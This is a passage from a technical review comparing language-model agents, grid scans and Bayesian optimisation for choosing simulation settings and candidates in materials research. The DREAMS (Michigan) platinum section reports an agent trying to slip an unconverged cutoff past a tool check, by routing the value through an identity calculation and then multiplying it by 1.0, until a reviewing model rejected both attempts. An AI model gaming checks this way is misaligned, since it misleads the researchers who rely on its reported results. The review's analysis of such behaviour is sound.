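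The team also gave Bayesian optimisation the same budget of ten trials. It succeeded in 63 to 74% of tasks, depending on the accuracy level, compared with an average of 73 to 76% for the language models. Cao and colleagues report that the language models were clearly more efficient when the accuracy requirement was loose, scoring 2.13 against 1.05. Most of that gap comes from one simulator of steady heat flow, where the language models scored 16.81 and Bayesian optimisation scored 6.13. Without that simulator, the averages would be 0.66 and 0.55. At the strictest accuracy level, both methods scored 0.71 for efficiency.

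Their explanation for the difference is still plausible. The optimiser tends to try extreme values early because they are informative, and an extremely fine run meets the tolerance but takes an enormous amount of computation. But a single setting that steadily trades computation for accuracy is a poor test of Bayesian optimisation's strengths, which lie in searching over several parameters.

### Letting the model call a scan

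Cao and colleagues recommend that the language model call a scanning routine instead of searching by its own reasoning. They tested a similar method, in which the model supplied a starting value and ordinary code refined it. The success rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than when the model ran its own trials, but the method used nearly twice as much computation as a plain scan because the models chose starting values that were too fine. In one task, a model set the number that controls the time step to 0.10 when 0.50 would have been enough, and the search used 13.8 times as much computation as the reference.

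So the starting value should come from the coarse end or the middle of the range, and the model's judgement is better used to choose which setting to test, over what range and to what tolerance. The benchmark did not include an agent that decides when to run a scan.

Its other limits matter for materials research. None of the simulators does DFT. Each task varies one setting and fixes the rest, because the compute needed for an exhaustive reference grows as n^k for k settings with n values each. The models had no auxiliary tools, so they could not write a script, plot a result or read a log file, as a current coding agent routinely would. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may avoid some of the mistakes above.

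The results also varied widely between simulators. On EPOCH, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 95% of tasks with less than a third of the scan's computation, while GPT-5 used five times as much as the scan. These success rates are weak evidence of how an agent would perform in late 2026. But the way computation adds up across a sweep doesn't depend on the language model, and it limits how much even a perfect guess could save when someone wants evidence of convergence.

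### DFTBench and the price of accuracy

Hu and colleagues built DFTBench to test their agent TritonDFT on a similar question about DFT itself. It contains 68 crystals of ten types, from simple metals to magnetic and topological materials. Experts ran convergence tests on all of them and recorded the settings that met each of the three tolerances with the least computation.

TritonDFT runs Quantum ESPRESSO with settings chosen by a language model. The model proposes values, estimates how far the result would be from the requested accuracy, and revises the proposal. It can also draw on settings that worked for similar materials and reject runs that fail to converge. This makes its guess more careful than a single answer would be, but TritonDFT does not sweep the settings.

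| Model | Passed at 20 meV per atom | Relative cost | Passed at 1 meV per atom | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 14.29 | 47.1% | 4.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 3.77 | 14.9% | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 1.85 | 13.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.3% | 2.38 | 21.6% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.62 | 4.5% | 0.58 |

A relative cost of 1 means that the agent's settings used as much computing as the experts' least demanding adequate settings. A value below 1 presumably means that the agent's settings were inadequate. GPT-5.2 passed most often, but at the loosest tolerance it used 14 times the necessary computing. Claude Opus 4.5 erred in the other direction and usually chose settings that were too coarse.

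For every model in the table, the computation its settings require relative to the experts' falls by a factor of about three to four from the loosest tolerance to the strictest. The simplest explanation is that the experts' settings required more computation as the tolerance tightened, while the models' settings hardly changed. If so, the models mostly gave their usual values whatever accuracy the user requested, much as Cao and colleagues found in fluid simulations.

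On a few representative materials, letting GPT-5.2 revise its proposal cut the compute needed by up to 4.1 times compared with a one-shot guess, while still meeting the tolerance. Every model did poorly on magnetic materials, with pass rates below 6%. These materials need a sensible starting arrangement of the atoms' magnetic moments as well as fine numerical settings, and increasing the resolution can't make up for a wrong arrangement. The best model recognised just over half of the 39 materials that needed special treatment of this kind, such as a correction for weak forces between layers.

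Hu and colleagues describe the accuracy of the complete workflow as consistently high for the stronger models. That is hard to accept for the relaxed structures, because GPT-5.2's lattice parameters differed from those of the strictest human calculations by 5.7% on average, using the parameter with the largest difference for each crystal. This figure doesn't include errors from the functional.

The experts' convergence tests took a little over 500 processor-hours, or about seven and a half per material. On the team's 64-core machine, the tests for each material would take under ten minutes if the work divided perfectly. An agent therefore has little reason to guess the settings for crystals this small instead of running the tests.

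### Convergence tests in DREAMS (Michigan)

DREAMS (Michigan) runs a sweep, first over the cutoff and then over the k-point mesh. Its agent proposes a range of values and a tolerance, and Quantum ESPRESSO calculates the energies. A fixed tool, rather than the language model, then picks the least computationally demanding value whose energy is within 1 millielectronvolt per atom of the finest run's. Wang and colleagues note that more comprehensive automated methods exist but generally need more calculations.

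The first test of the system used Sol27LC, a benchmark of 27 elemental crystals. The agent built every structure correctly and chose cutoffs between 40 and 70 rydberg (one rydberg is 13.6 electronvolts). Its lattice constants differed from a human expert's by 0.36 to 1.00% on average, depending on the type of crystal.

In the platinum study, a harder test, the agent's first cutoff sweep ran from 40 to 80 rydberg. The energy was still changing at the top of the range, so the tool returned no value. The agent tried twice to record 80 as a result anyway, first by passing it through a calculation that returned its input unchanged, then by multiplying it by 1.0. A second language model, which reviews such steps, rejected both attempts. The agent continued with 80 as a provisional value until a later check made it extend the sweep, which gave a cutoff of 95 rydberg. The agent then repeated the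 k-point and slab-thickness tests at the new cutoff.

The same checks can be overly strict. The agent had used 12 ångström of empty space above the slab throughout, a reasonable but untested value. The reviewing model rejected the final report for this reason, so the agent ran another convergence test and a second round of production calculations. The test showed that 12 ångström had been adequate and that 10 would also be enough. Wang and colleagues argue that such a test may look redundant in one study but becomes valuable when thousands of calculations reuse the setting.

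The final energy difference between the two binding sites was 0.1078 electronvolts, compared with the expert's 0.108. With the checks switched off, the agent also came within 0.2% of the expert's answer, although only 81% of the essential steps succeeded. The calculations for the slab-thickness and empty-space tests had not converged, so the agent picked values that seemed reasonable. Its answer was close partly because errors in the slab, the molecule and the combined system cancelled. They may not cancel on another surface, so agreement with a known answer is weak evidence that an agent chose its settings well. Full checking used about 13 times as many input tokens, the units of text that a language model reads.

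Wang and colleagues ran two other agent systems, MDCrow and ChemGraph, with the same language model and DFT tools. All three systems calculated the lattice constant of lithium equally well. On platinum, MDCrow never finished, and ChemGraph repeated calculations, overwrote its own files and gave an answer that was off by 389%. A short convergence study like the lithium one evidently doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones.

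### How little the language model has to do

Sharma leaves even less of the decision to the language model. The model, small enough to run on a laptop's graphics card, reads each result and chooses whether to refine the real-space mesh, the k-points or the set of functions that describe the electrons. Ordinary code rejects any change that would reduce the computation required. It also stops the process once the energy changes by no more than 5 millielectronvolts per atom and the lattice constant by no more than 0.5% between successive runs. Where the relaxed crystal kept its expected form, the lattice constants were within 2.3% of published values on average.

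As Sharma describes it, the stopping rule compares only the last two runs, so if refining the mesh changes little, the test can end while the k-points are still too coarse. A plain script that swept each setting in turn would avoid this and need no language model. Such tools already exist. *Automatic generation of input files with optimised k-point meshes for Quantum Espresso* (2025) presents one for k-points and cites a 2019 study that used machine learning to predict both k-points and cutoffs. A comparison with such a tool would be the fairest test of what the agents in TritonDFT and DREAMS (Michigan) add to the choice of settings, but neither reports one.

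## Choosing the next calculation: grid, random choice, Bayesian optimisation or an agent

Once the numerical settings are chosen, a researcher must decide which candidates to calculate and in what order. A full grid search calculates every candidate on a fixed list, so the order does not affect the answer. Order matters when there is computing time for only some of them. The researcher can then pick at random, use a statistical method such as Bayesian optimisation, or ask a language model to choose. In published tests on materials, Bayesian optimisation has mostly done better than a language model that simply names its next choice. Agents that can also write and run code look stronger, although the broadest test of them included no materials.

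### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

Random choice can work better than a grid when only one of the parameters matters. A grid of 20 by 20 points uses 400 runs but tests only 20 values of each parameter, while 400 random points test 400 values of each. A random search can also stop at any time, whereas a researcher has to fix the size of a grid in advance. However, random search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next calculation.

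Bayesian optimisation uses the results of completed runs to choose the next one. The software starts with a few runs, often chosen at random, and fits a statistical model to their results. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates have similar properties. For each candidate x not yet run, the model gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with distance from completed runs. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two numbers into a score. The software runs the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to the data and fits the model again. The loop ends when it reaches a set limit on computation or the results stop improving.

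A popular acquisition function is expected improvement. Call the best value so far b, and suppose that higher is better. A new run that gives a value f improves on b by f − b if f is larger, and by nothing if it isn't. Expected improvement is the average of that gain over all the values the model allows, weighted by their probability:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − b) / σ(x)

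Φ(z) is the model's probability that the candidate will beat b, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first term is large when the candidate's predicted value is high, and the second is large when the prediction is very uncertain.

For example, suppose the best material so far scores 10. Candidate A has a predicted value of 10.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and candidate B has a predicted value of 9 with an uncertainty of 3. The formula gives 0.54 for A and 0.76 for B, so the software runs B. B has only a 37% chance of beating the current best, but its gain could be large, while A can offer only a small one. As results come in, the uncertainties shrink and the search concentrates on the most promising region.

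### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Self-driving labs, which pair automated equipment with an algorithm that picks each experiment, mostly rely on Bayesian optimisation. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured how much it saves. They use two measures. The acceleration factor is the number of trials a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs:

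AF = n_reference / n_tested

If random choice takes 60 trials to reach the target and Bayesian optimisation takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6.

The enhancement factor keeps the number of trials the same for both methods and compares their best results:

EF = best_tested / best_reference

If the strongest alloy after 20 trials has a strength of 1,200 megapascals with one method and 1,000 with the other, the enhancement factor is 1.2. Adding a constant to every value changes this ratio, so it would be useless for total energies in DFT, which have an arbitrary zero. The acceleration factor is therefore usually the better choice for calculations.

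The acceleration factors in the review range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Enhancement factors based on the measured property mostly lie between 1 and 2. They peak at about 10 to 20 trials per parameter, or 30 to 60 trials for a search over three parameters. After that, the advantage over random choice slowly shrinks, because the order of testing matters little when a search tests most of the candidates.

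Acceleration tends to be greater in searches with more parameters. Suppose the good materials occupy a fifth of each parameter's range. Random choice then finds a good material about once in 5 trials with one parameter, once in 25 with two and once in 625 with four. Bayesian optimisation can use the results of failed trials to choose a better direction, so the number of trials it needs grows more slowly as parameters are added. The trend in the review comes from comparing studies of different materials, though, and acceleration in four-parameter searches alone ranges from 1.4 to 100.

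Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving labs are on average six times faster than random sampling, but the 33 cases they list also include comparisons with grids, human experts and other algorithms. Only 19 compare an algorithm with random choice, and their median acceleration factor is 5. Four cases use a grid as the reference, with factors of 2.5, 18, 33 and 56. The factors of 18 and 56 come from the same study, which tested a grid of 600 designs for 3D-printed structures, three times each. These two factors differ only in which result served as the target. An acceleration factor therefore means little without its reference method and target.

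In one study, fifty chemists and an optimiser each tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction by choosing from recorded experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher in the first five trials. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and it later found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. Unlike the optimiser, the chemists started with some knowledge of chemistry. A language model has also been trained on a lot of chemistry, so it might match the chemists' early yields and still go on to find the best conditions, as the optimiser did.

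### Five language models and four pools of materials

*LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) tested this on four tasks. Each trial meant looking up an existing measurement, but the problem of choosing what to try next is the same as for calculations. Two tasks used 921 thin films of iron, cobalt and nickel. One was to find the film with the largest Kerr rotation (how far a magnetic surface turns the polarisation of reflected light), and the other was to find the film with the highest coercivity (how strongly it resists demagnetisation). The third task was to find the strongest of 312 steels, and the fourth was to find which of 81 ceramics stretches most in an electric field (electrostrain).

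The five language models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. At each step, a model received the results so far and a shuffled list of all remaining candidates, and replied with the number of the candidate to test next. The team ran 25 searches with each language model and 25 with Bayesian optimisation, using the same 25 starting materials for each. It also ran 1,000 searches with random choice. A search ended when it reached the best material in the pool.

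It's easy to work out how long random choice should take. In a random order, the best of N candidates is equally likely to come first, second or last, so its average position is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

For 921 films, random choice should take 461 trials on average, and the team's simulation gave 462 for Kerr rotation. Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement took 8.4 trials. The language models took 23 to 111, far fewer than random choice but about 3 to 13 times as many as Bayesian optimisation.

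Dividing the random average by each method's average gives the acceleration factors:

| Method | Kerr rotation (921) | Coercivity (921) | Steel strength (312) | Electrostrain (81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, trials needed | 462 | 448 | 159 | 40 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 55 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
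| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The first three columns give approximate figures for the largest Qwen model, because the team showed it the candidates in groups of up to 300 to reduce computation.

Every model did better than random choice on every task, even though none had been trained on these problems. But Bayesian optimisation came first on three of the four tasks. Its factor drops from 55 for Kerr rotation to 4.9 for coercivity, although both tasks use the same 921 film compositions. Coercivity varies much less smoothly with composition, so the results from one film are less useful for predicting those of films with similar compositions.

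On electrostrain, three of the five models beat Bayesian optimisation. DeepSeek needed 13.9 trials on average, compared with 18.5 for Bayesian optimisation. With only 25 searches and widely varying results, each average is uncertain by two or three trials, so the lead could easily be luck.

The electrostrain task also shows how much Bayesian optimisation depends on its setup. The data describe each ceramic by eight composition values and seven other properties. When the team gave the Gaussian process all fifteen, it needed 37.3 trials, hardly fewer than random choice. With the eight composition values alone it needed 18.5, and the team used this version in the comparison. The language models received all fifteen and didn't have this problem. A researcher starting a new search wouldn't know which description works better and could choose the worse one. However, the team's Gaussian process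 was a basic one that applied a single length scale to all features. Fitting a separate scale to each would have let it give less weight to the irrelevant ones.

These acceleration factors also depend on the goal being the single best material. If any of m good candidates in a pool of N will do, random choice finds the first one after (N + 1) / (m + 1) trials on average. With ten acceptable films among the 921, that is 84 trials instead of 461, and the acceleration factor for Kerr rotation would probably be much lower than 55. In a real search, nobody would know at the ninth trial that the best film had already been found, because confirming that requires running the whole pool.

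### How the list affects a model's choice

Language models sometimes choose an entry because of its position in a list. The team shuffled the list at every step, so a good choice should be equally likely to appear anywhere in it. On the steels, DeepSeek almost never picked anything beyond the first 100 entries, so it was in effect searching a random third of the pool each time. This may explain why it was the slowest of the five models on the steels.

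Demir and colleagues therefore tried a tournament, in which the model picked a winner from each group of 20 candidates, then repeated this with the winners until one remained. On Kerr rotation, all five models improved, to between 13 and 22 trials. On coercivity, Gemma rose from 210 trials to 390, and Qwen3.5-27B rose from 195 to 469, which is slightly worse than random choice. No group size worked well on every task. Choosing one of 920 films this way also takes 50 calls to the model, while a Gaussian process scores all the films in one pass.

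The team also combined the two methods by asking the language model to choose from shortlists of the 2 to 16 candidates with the highest expected improvement. Its choices scored about the same as random picks from the same shortlists, so any information about these materials in the model didn't improve the results.

The tests leave out much of what an agent can do. The team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and told them to answer with a single number. The models couldn't run code, plot the data or fit a curve. Larger commercial models might also have done better, but the team didn't test them, partly because of their price.

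### A 70% saving

An earlier study, *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (Wang and Espinosa Castañeda, 2025), had more favourable results. It reports that a language model cut the number of experiments by over 70% on four materials datasets and consistently outperformed conventional machine-learning models. The language model describes an experiment to run next, and a second model finds the closest match in the pool.

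According to the review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the 70% saving is relative to testing every candidate in the pool. Random choice finds the best candidate halfway through the pool on average, so finding it after 30% is an acceleration factor of only about 1.7 over random choice. In the RIKEN study, Bayesian optimisation found the strongest steel after 43 of 312 trials, a saving of 86% by the same measure.

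Demir and colleagues tried a similar procedure on the steels but did not reproduce the language model's claimed advantage over conventional methods. The procedure took 49 trials with Gemma, slightly more than choosing from the list, and 124 with Qwen3.5-27B. Demir and colleagues used open-weight models and had each one do its own matching, while the earlier study used commercial models and a specialised matching program. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Running both sets of models through one procedure and comparing them with the same well-tuned Gaussian process would settle it.

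### Whether the models learn from results

A language model could beat random choice using only its prior knowledge, without learning from results during the search. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested for this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, using an agent that chose which genes to switch off in cells, 128 at a time for five rounds. They secretly shuffled the results the agent received. Its choices did not get worse, which suggests it had not been learning from the results.

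The agent did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, it found an average of 59.4 useful genes in one dataset with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. It did slightly better with shuffled results on three of the five datasets. Smaller open models showed the same pattern. The agent's success came from prior knowledge of the genes, and the rounds of feedback made no measurable difference.

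In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the better of two classical methods usually beat the agent, but the Gaussian process by itself lost to the agent on several gene datasets. These results are more mixed than their claim that classical methods consistently outperformed the agent. Their more useful result is a hybrid, in which the language model names five promising candidates and ordinary code fills the rest of the batch with the most similar untested ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, one version of the hybrid found 179 useful genes in the first dataset, compared with 139 for the Gaussian process. Replacing the model's five suggestions with random ones reduced the number to 76, so the model's knowledge improved the selection. On two of three sets of molecules, however, a classical method still did better.

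Newer models do seem to use the results. The RIKEN team removed all mention of steel, elements and strength from the prompts, leaving only columns of numbers and scores. Nine of ten combinations of model and procedure still beat random choice. Unless the models recognised the steels from the numbers alone, they must have learned from the scores. Restoring the materials information helped in eight of the ten, including all five where the model saw the whole list.

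An LLM may do well on a test problem because it recognises the problem and remembers the answer. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026), from the biotechnology company Genentech, reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on five well-known mathematical functions, each in its original form and in a disguised form with the axes reordered, flipped and stretched. Opus 5 beat Bayesian optimisation on most of the ten tasks, but its reasoning showed that it often identified the function and recalled where the optimum lay. On the functions with more parameters, Opus 5 did clearly worse when they were disguised, while Bayesian optimisation did equally well on both forms.

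Many standard materials datasets are public, so a language model may have seen the answers in training. The 2025 study by Wang and Espinosa Castañeda included one dataset, on membrane stiffness, that was absent from the training data. The model did well on it too, especially when the prompt described how the membranes were made, so memory can't fully explain the model's performance.

### Agents that write code, and agents that only steer an optimiser

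A language model that can write code can combine its own judgement with statistics by fitting a Gaussian process itself. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later version of one of the RIKEN models, in two setups. In one, it read the results and named the next candidate. In the other, it was an agent with a workspace where it could run Python and analyse the data before choosing.

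The agent scored higher in all five subject areas, by 30% on average, and beat the best conventional optimiser in four of them. On mathematical test functions it scored 0.66, against 0.59 for the best optimiser and 0.46 for the model without code. On chip layout it narrowly beat the best optimiser, 0.54 to 0.53, and on database tuning it lost, 0.53 to 0.66. The score combines the best final result with how quickly the search reached it, so it can't be converted into an acceleration factor.

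Giving the agent a ready-made Gaussian process as an extra tool didn't reliably help, and the average score across eight tasks went from 0.589 to 0.574. The agent could presumably already write whatever analysis it needed. Chen and colleagues also found that a conventional optimiser can effectively take over a search the agent has begun, which is consistent with the chemists' lead in the first few trials.

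None of the benchmark's five areas was materials, although one was molecular design. The benchmark also counts only candidate evaluations, not the agent's own computing. That is reasonable when each evaluation is a DFT run lasting hours, but less so when a machine-learned potential takes seconds.

An agent can also have a much smaller role. In *Agentic Resource Allocation for Batch Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization in Autonomous Materials Discovery*, Robinson, Padhy and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimisation to choose alloys and let a language model, GPT-4o, adjust two of the optimiser's settings. The first was how to divide each batch of five trials between alloys likely to improve on the best so far and alloys for which the statistical model's predictions were uncertain. The second was how strongly these exploratory trials should favour uncertain alloys. The team compared this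 with plain Bayesian optimisation, which used all five trials for likely improvements, and with a fixed schedule that explored first and refined later.

One of the two problems was to search heat-resistant alloys of seven metals for a high melting point and a low density. No single alloy is best at both, so the team measured how much of the range of best compromises each search had covered. Plain Bayesian optimisation reached 90% of the maximum in 6.2 batches, the more flexible of two versions of the agent in 7.4, and the fixed schedule in 9.8. The flexible version's acceleration factor relative to plain Bayesian optimisation is therefore about 0.84, so it was slower. By the end, all the methods had covered more than 99%. On a harder problem with magnetic alloys, their final results were about equal.

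The agent did gather more information about the region around the best alloys, 37% more on the first problem and 49% more on the second. Robinson and colleagues consider this a good trade because a well-explored region is useful if the goals change later, but they didn't test whether the extra information leads to better alloys or better predictions. When they cut the heat-resistant search to ten batches, the same agent did worse than both plain Bayesian optimisation and the fixed schedule, and 3 of its 25 searches never reached 90%. A newer model given more information might do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the prompts gave it only statistics about the search and the mix of elements in the best alloys.

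The study also gives an unusually direct comparison with a grid, because the team listed every allowed composition in steps of 5%, a total of 9,454 heat-resistant alloys. Plain Bayesian optimisation covered 99.8% of the best compromises after 280 trials, or 3% of the grid. The team could identify the best compromises in the whole grid because they used a fast predictive model to get the properties, instead of experiments or DFT.

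*Agentic-MatriBO* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a role between these extremes. The language model proposes a statistical model, an acquisition function and a plan for picking candidates. Ordinary software then checks that these components are compatible and approves each candidate before the trial. A check like this could catch mismatched components, but probably not a poor choice of features like the one in the electrostrain task, because all the components there worked together correctly.

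### MatClaw's search over field and temperature

MatClaw, the agent that writes its own Python, has carried out a search of this kind in a real materials simulation. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) studied a single layer of copper indium thiophosphate, a ferroelectric material. Each copper atom sits slightly above or below the middle of the layer, and an electric field can push it to the other side. The atoms may flip independently or one after another along a row. The researchers wanted to find a combination of field and temperature that makes them flip one after another.

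The researchers asked the agent to measure, after each molecular dynamics run, how much the delay between two atoms' flips grows with the distance between them. This slope is near zero if the atoms flip at random or all at once, and a slope above 0.3 picoseconds per site counted as clear domino behaviour. The researchers also set the field range (0 to −0.3 volts per ångström), the temperature range (0 to 250 kelvin), the starting point and a limit of two runs per round.

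The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, began near 200 kelvin with weak fields, where few atoms flipped or they flipped in random order. It then tried stronger fields at 50 to 100 kelvin, and the slope rose to as much as 0.27. Fields of 0.18 to 0.20 were too strong, because nearly all the atoms flipped together, and weaker fields or lower temperatures produced no flipping. In the seventh round, at a field of −0.16 and 50 kelvin, the slope reached 0.321. By then the agent had used 14 runs of about 15 minutes each, or 3.5 hours of computing.

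The search was sensible, and the agent got useful information from runs that would have been hard for a standard optimiser to use. When too few atoms flip, there is no meaningful slope to put into a Gaussian process, but a person or a language model can still conclude that the field was too weak.

The result is less secure than the description of clear domino behaviour suggests. The best slope was only 7% above the threshold of 0.3, and it came from one simulation in which 42 of 50 copper atoms flipped. Atoms at 50 kelvin still move randomly, so a repeat run could fall below the threshold. Stopping at the first value above the threshold also makes a lucky result more likely. Two or three repeats with the same settings would have taken less than an hour.

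It is also impossible to tell how many simulations the agent saved, because Zhang and Yakobson ran no grid, random search or optimiser for comparison. They write that a full grid would need hundreds of simulations. For example, steps of 0.02 in the field and 25 kelvin in temperature would give a grid of 16 by 11 points, or 176 runs, which would include the agent's best point. If that were the only point above the threshold, random choice would need about 88 runs to find it, and the agent's acceleration factor would be about 6. If a dozen points were above the threshold, random choice would need about 14 runs, roughly as many as the agent, which would then have saved nothing. Nobody has counted the good points, but there may well be few of them, because the domino pattern appears only in a fairly narrow band of fields.

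### Fewer runs or fewer hours

The illustrative grid needs 44 hours of computing, over twelve times as much as the agent's 14 runs. The time a researcher has to wait is a different matter, because the grid's runs can all start at once and the agent's could not. Leaving out the agent's thinking time and any waiting for machines, the two compare as follows:

| Machines available | Agent, 14 runs in 7 rounds | Grid, 176 runs |
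|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 hours | 44 hours |
| 2 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 22 hours |
| 26 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 176 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 15 minutes |

With 30 machines or more, the grid finishes first. On a shared cluster its lead may be larger, because the agent's seven rounds can mean waiting in the queue seven times. The agent's search makes more sense when machines are scarce, each run takes days, or there are too many parameters for any cluster to run the full grid.

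A search that picks ten candidates at a time needs fewer rounds but makes each choice with less information. In the Genentech tests, Bayesian optimisation did about as well with four points per round as with one, for the same total number of trials, but Opus 5 did somewhat worse. On one three-parameter function, Opus 5's average distance from the best possible value rose from about 0.000001 to 0.0016, and to 0.011 when Hu and colleagues disguised the function. Those gaps are small, and few materials problems need that much precision. For a group with a few dozen machines, Bayesian optimisation in batches is probably the safest default.

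The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Zhang and Yakobson began by noting that nobody had mapped where independent flipping gives way to the domino pattern. The agent's 14 runs found one point that seems to lie on the domino side of that boundary, and several that don't. The 176-run grid would be far more useful for mapping the boundary.

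## Setting and changing the search space: the literature and new ideas

In every search described so far, including MatClaw's, a person first decided what to vary and over what range. Grid search and Bayesian optimisation both search only within those limits, so even a perfect search can't correct a mistake in setting them.

A language model might help by reading the literature and suggesting sensible ranges to search. Early tests of this are encouraging but small. A model might also propose options that nobody listed. The controlled comparisons of this come from machine learning, where agents that both proposed options and searched through them have at best tied with the best ordinary optimisers. Agents did better when they shared the work with an optimiser.

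### From papers to ranges and starting points

Narrowing the parameter ranges saves a lot of work because the savings multiply. Halving the range of each of five parameters leaves 1/32 of the search space. A grid with 20 values per parameter would shrink from 3.2 million runs to 100,000 at the same spacing. But the best settings may lie in the part that was cut.

Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing like a chemist*, automated this step for a laboratory recipe. The same procedure would work for choosing which temperatures or compositions to simulate. The team, from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, wanted to make thin films of Rb₃BiI₆, a compound of rubidium, bismuth and iodine. They found no record of anyone making it. They used spin coating, in which a researcher puts a solution on a spinning glass plate and then heats the film. Its five main settings are the spin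 speed, the concentration, the heating temperature, the mix of two solvents and the ratio of two salts.

The software first ran four searches on Google Scholar, and the team collected the papers it found. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, then extracted information about the target compound, compounds with the same type of formula, other compounds of the same elements, and general problems with making films. There were no reports on the target itself, so the useful conditions had to come from related compounds. The model used this information to propose a numerical range, a step size and a reason for each of the five settings. Finally, it proposed 12 starting recipes. It was instructed to mix cautious and exploratory recipes and to leave out concentrations that probably wouldn't dissolve.

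Conditions from different papers can be compared only after a person or a program has converted them to a common form. Units are the easy part, because a few lines of ordinary code can convert them more reliably than a language model. For example, 300 milligrams of bismuth iodide per millilitre is almost the same concentration as 0.5 moles per litre.

Differences in equipment are harder to reconcile. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react in a hot tube and leave a thin solid layer. At the same flow rate, gas moves a quarter as fast in a tube twice as wide, so a flow rate copied from one furnace may be wrong for another. An agent can correct for this only if the paper gives the width of the tube it used and the laboratory has told the agent the width of its own tube.

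### The thin-film comparison

Sheng and colleagues compared the model's 12 recipes with 12 from Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way to spread a few points evenly. It divides each parameter's range into 12 slices and places one point in each. A grid with only two values for each of five parameters would need 32 recipes. The sampling used wide, generic ranges, such as 500 to 5,000 revolutions per minute for the spin speed and 100 to 300 °C for the heating.

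The team made each recipe three times, giving 36 films per group, and imaged them with a camera that records a full spectrum at every pixel. From these images, they scored how much of the glass each film covered, how uniform it was and how pure it appeared to be. The purity score is an indirect measure that is higher when the film has a single sharp band gap throughout and lower when it has gaps that match a known impurity.

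Nine of the 36 films from the model's recipes lay on the Pareto front, compared with three of the 36 from Latin hypercube sampling. A film is on the front if no other film is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

This threefold difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the twelve winning films were spread at random across two groups of 36, the split would be at least this uneven about one time in nine. The three copies of a recipe also tend to resemble each other, so the nine films may come from as few as three recipes. The scores are more convincing. Films from the model's recipes were clearly more uniform and apparently purer, although the statistical tests also treated the copies as independent. Coverage was high in both groups.

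The model chose both the ranges and the points within them, so the study can't show which produced the gain. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say the missing test is Latin hypercube sampling within the model's ranges. If the 12 recipes sampled this way did as well as the model's own, the gain would be due to the ranges.

Each group then went through three more rounds of six recipes, chosen by the same Bayesian optimisation method. The group that started with the model's recipes stayed ahead to the end. This group also kept the model's narrower ranges throughout, so its lead doesn't prove that good starting points have a lasting effect. The team ran each search only once, so luck may account for some of the lead.

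The best films may also not be the intended compound. X-ray measurements fit the expected crystal cell and show traces of a known impurity, but the team calls the identification provisional because it did not rule out some related compounds.

### Growing two-dimensional materials at Duke

Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University has used AI to choose recipes for growing two-dimensional semiconductors, which are crystals only a few atoms thick. The work is part of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026), a preprint with Google on connecting the company's hypothesis-generating system, Co-Scientist, to real experiments. Wang described the work to the journalist Sun Tao in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist who dares to hand the laboratory to AI", 2026).

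Wang's students had been comparing conditions from different papers and adapting them to their own furnace and gas lines, and they expected to need several more months. The group then gave the AI the published recipes and the limits of the lab's equipment. The material grew on the first attempt with the settings the AI recommended.

One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so this result needs repeating. Zhang Jiaheng, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Sun that the next step is to turn a single success into a stable success rate. Kang Wenbin of City University of Hong Kong was more enthusiastic and said that, if the result holds up, the gain over conventional self-driving labs would be orders of magnitude. Measuring the gain would require giving a student or a Bayesian optimiser the same papers and equipment limits and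 counting the attempts each needed.

Another experiment changed an ingredient. The group wanted to make the laboratory's first MXene, a type of layered compound that usually combines a metal with carbon or nitrogen. The usual route uses titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and reacts violently with air. The AI suggested hexachloroethane, a powder that is fairly stable in air. A search over temperatures and flow rates for titanium tetrachloride could not have found this option.

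The AI then generated more than 200 recipes, and after about 25 experiments the researchers saw the characteristic signal of the material they wanted. Schmidgall and colleagues report a layered material with key structural similarities to an MXene, but its atomic structure still needs confirmation. The substitution is the best laboratory example here of an AI system usefully changing a search space, though the experiment did not test whether a chemist might have thought of it too.

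### What published recipes leave out

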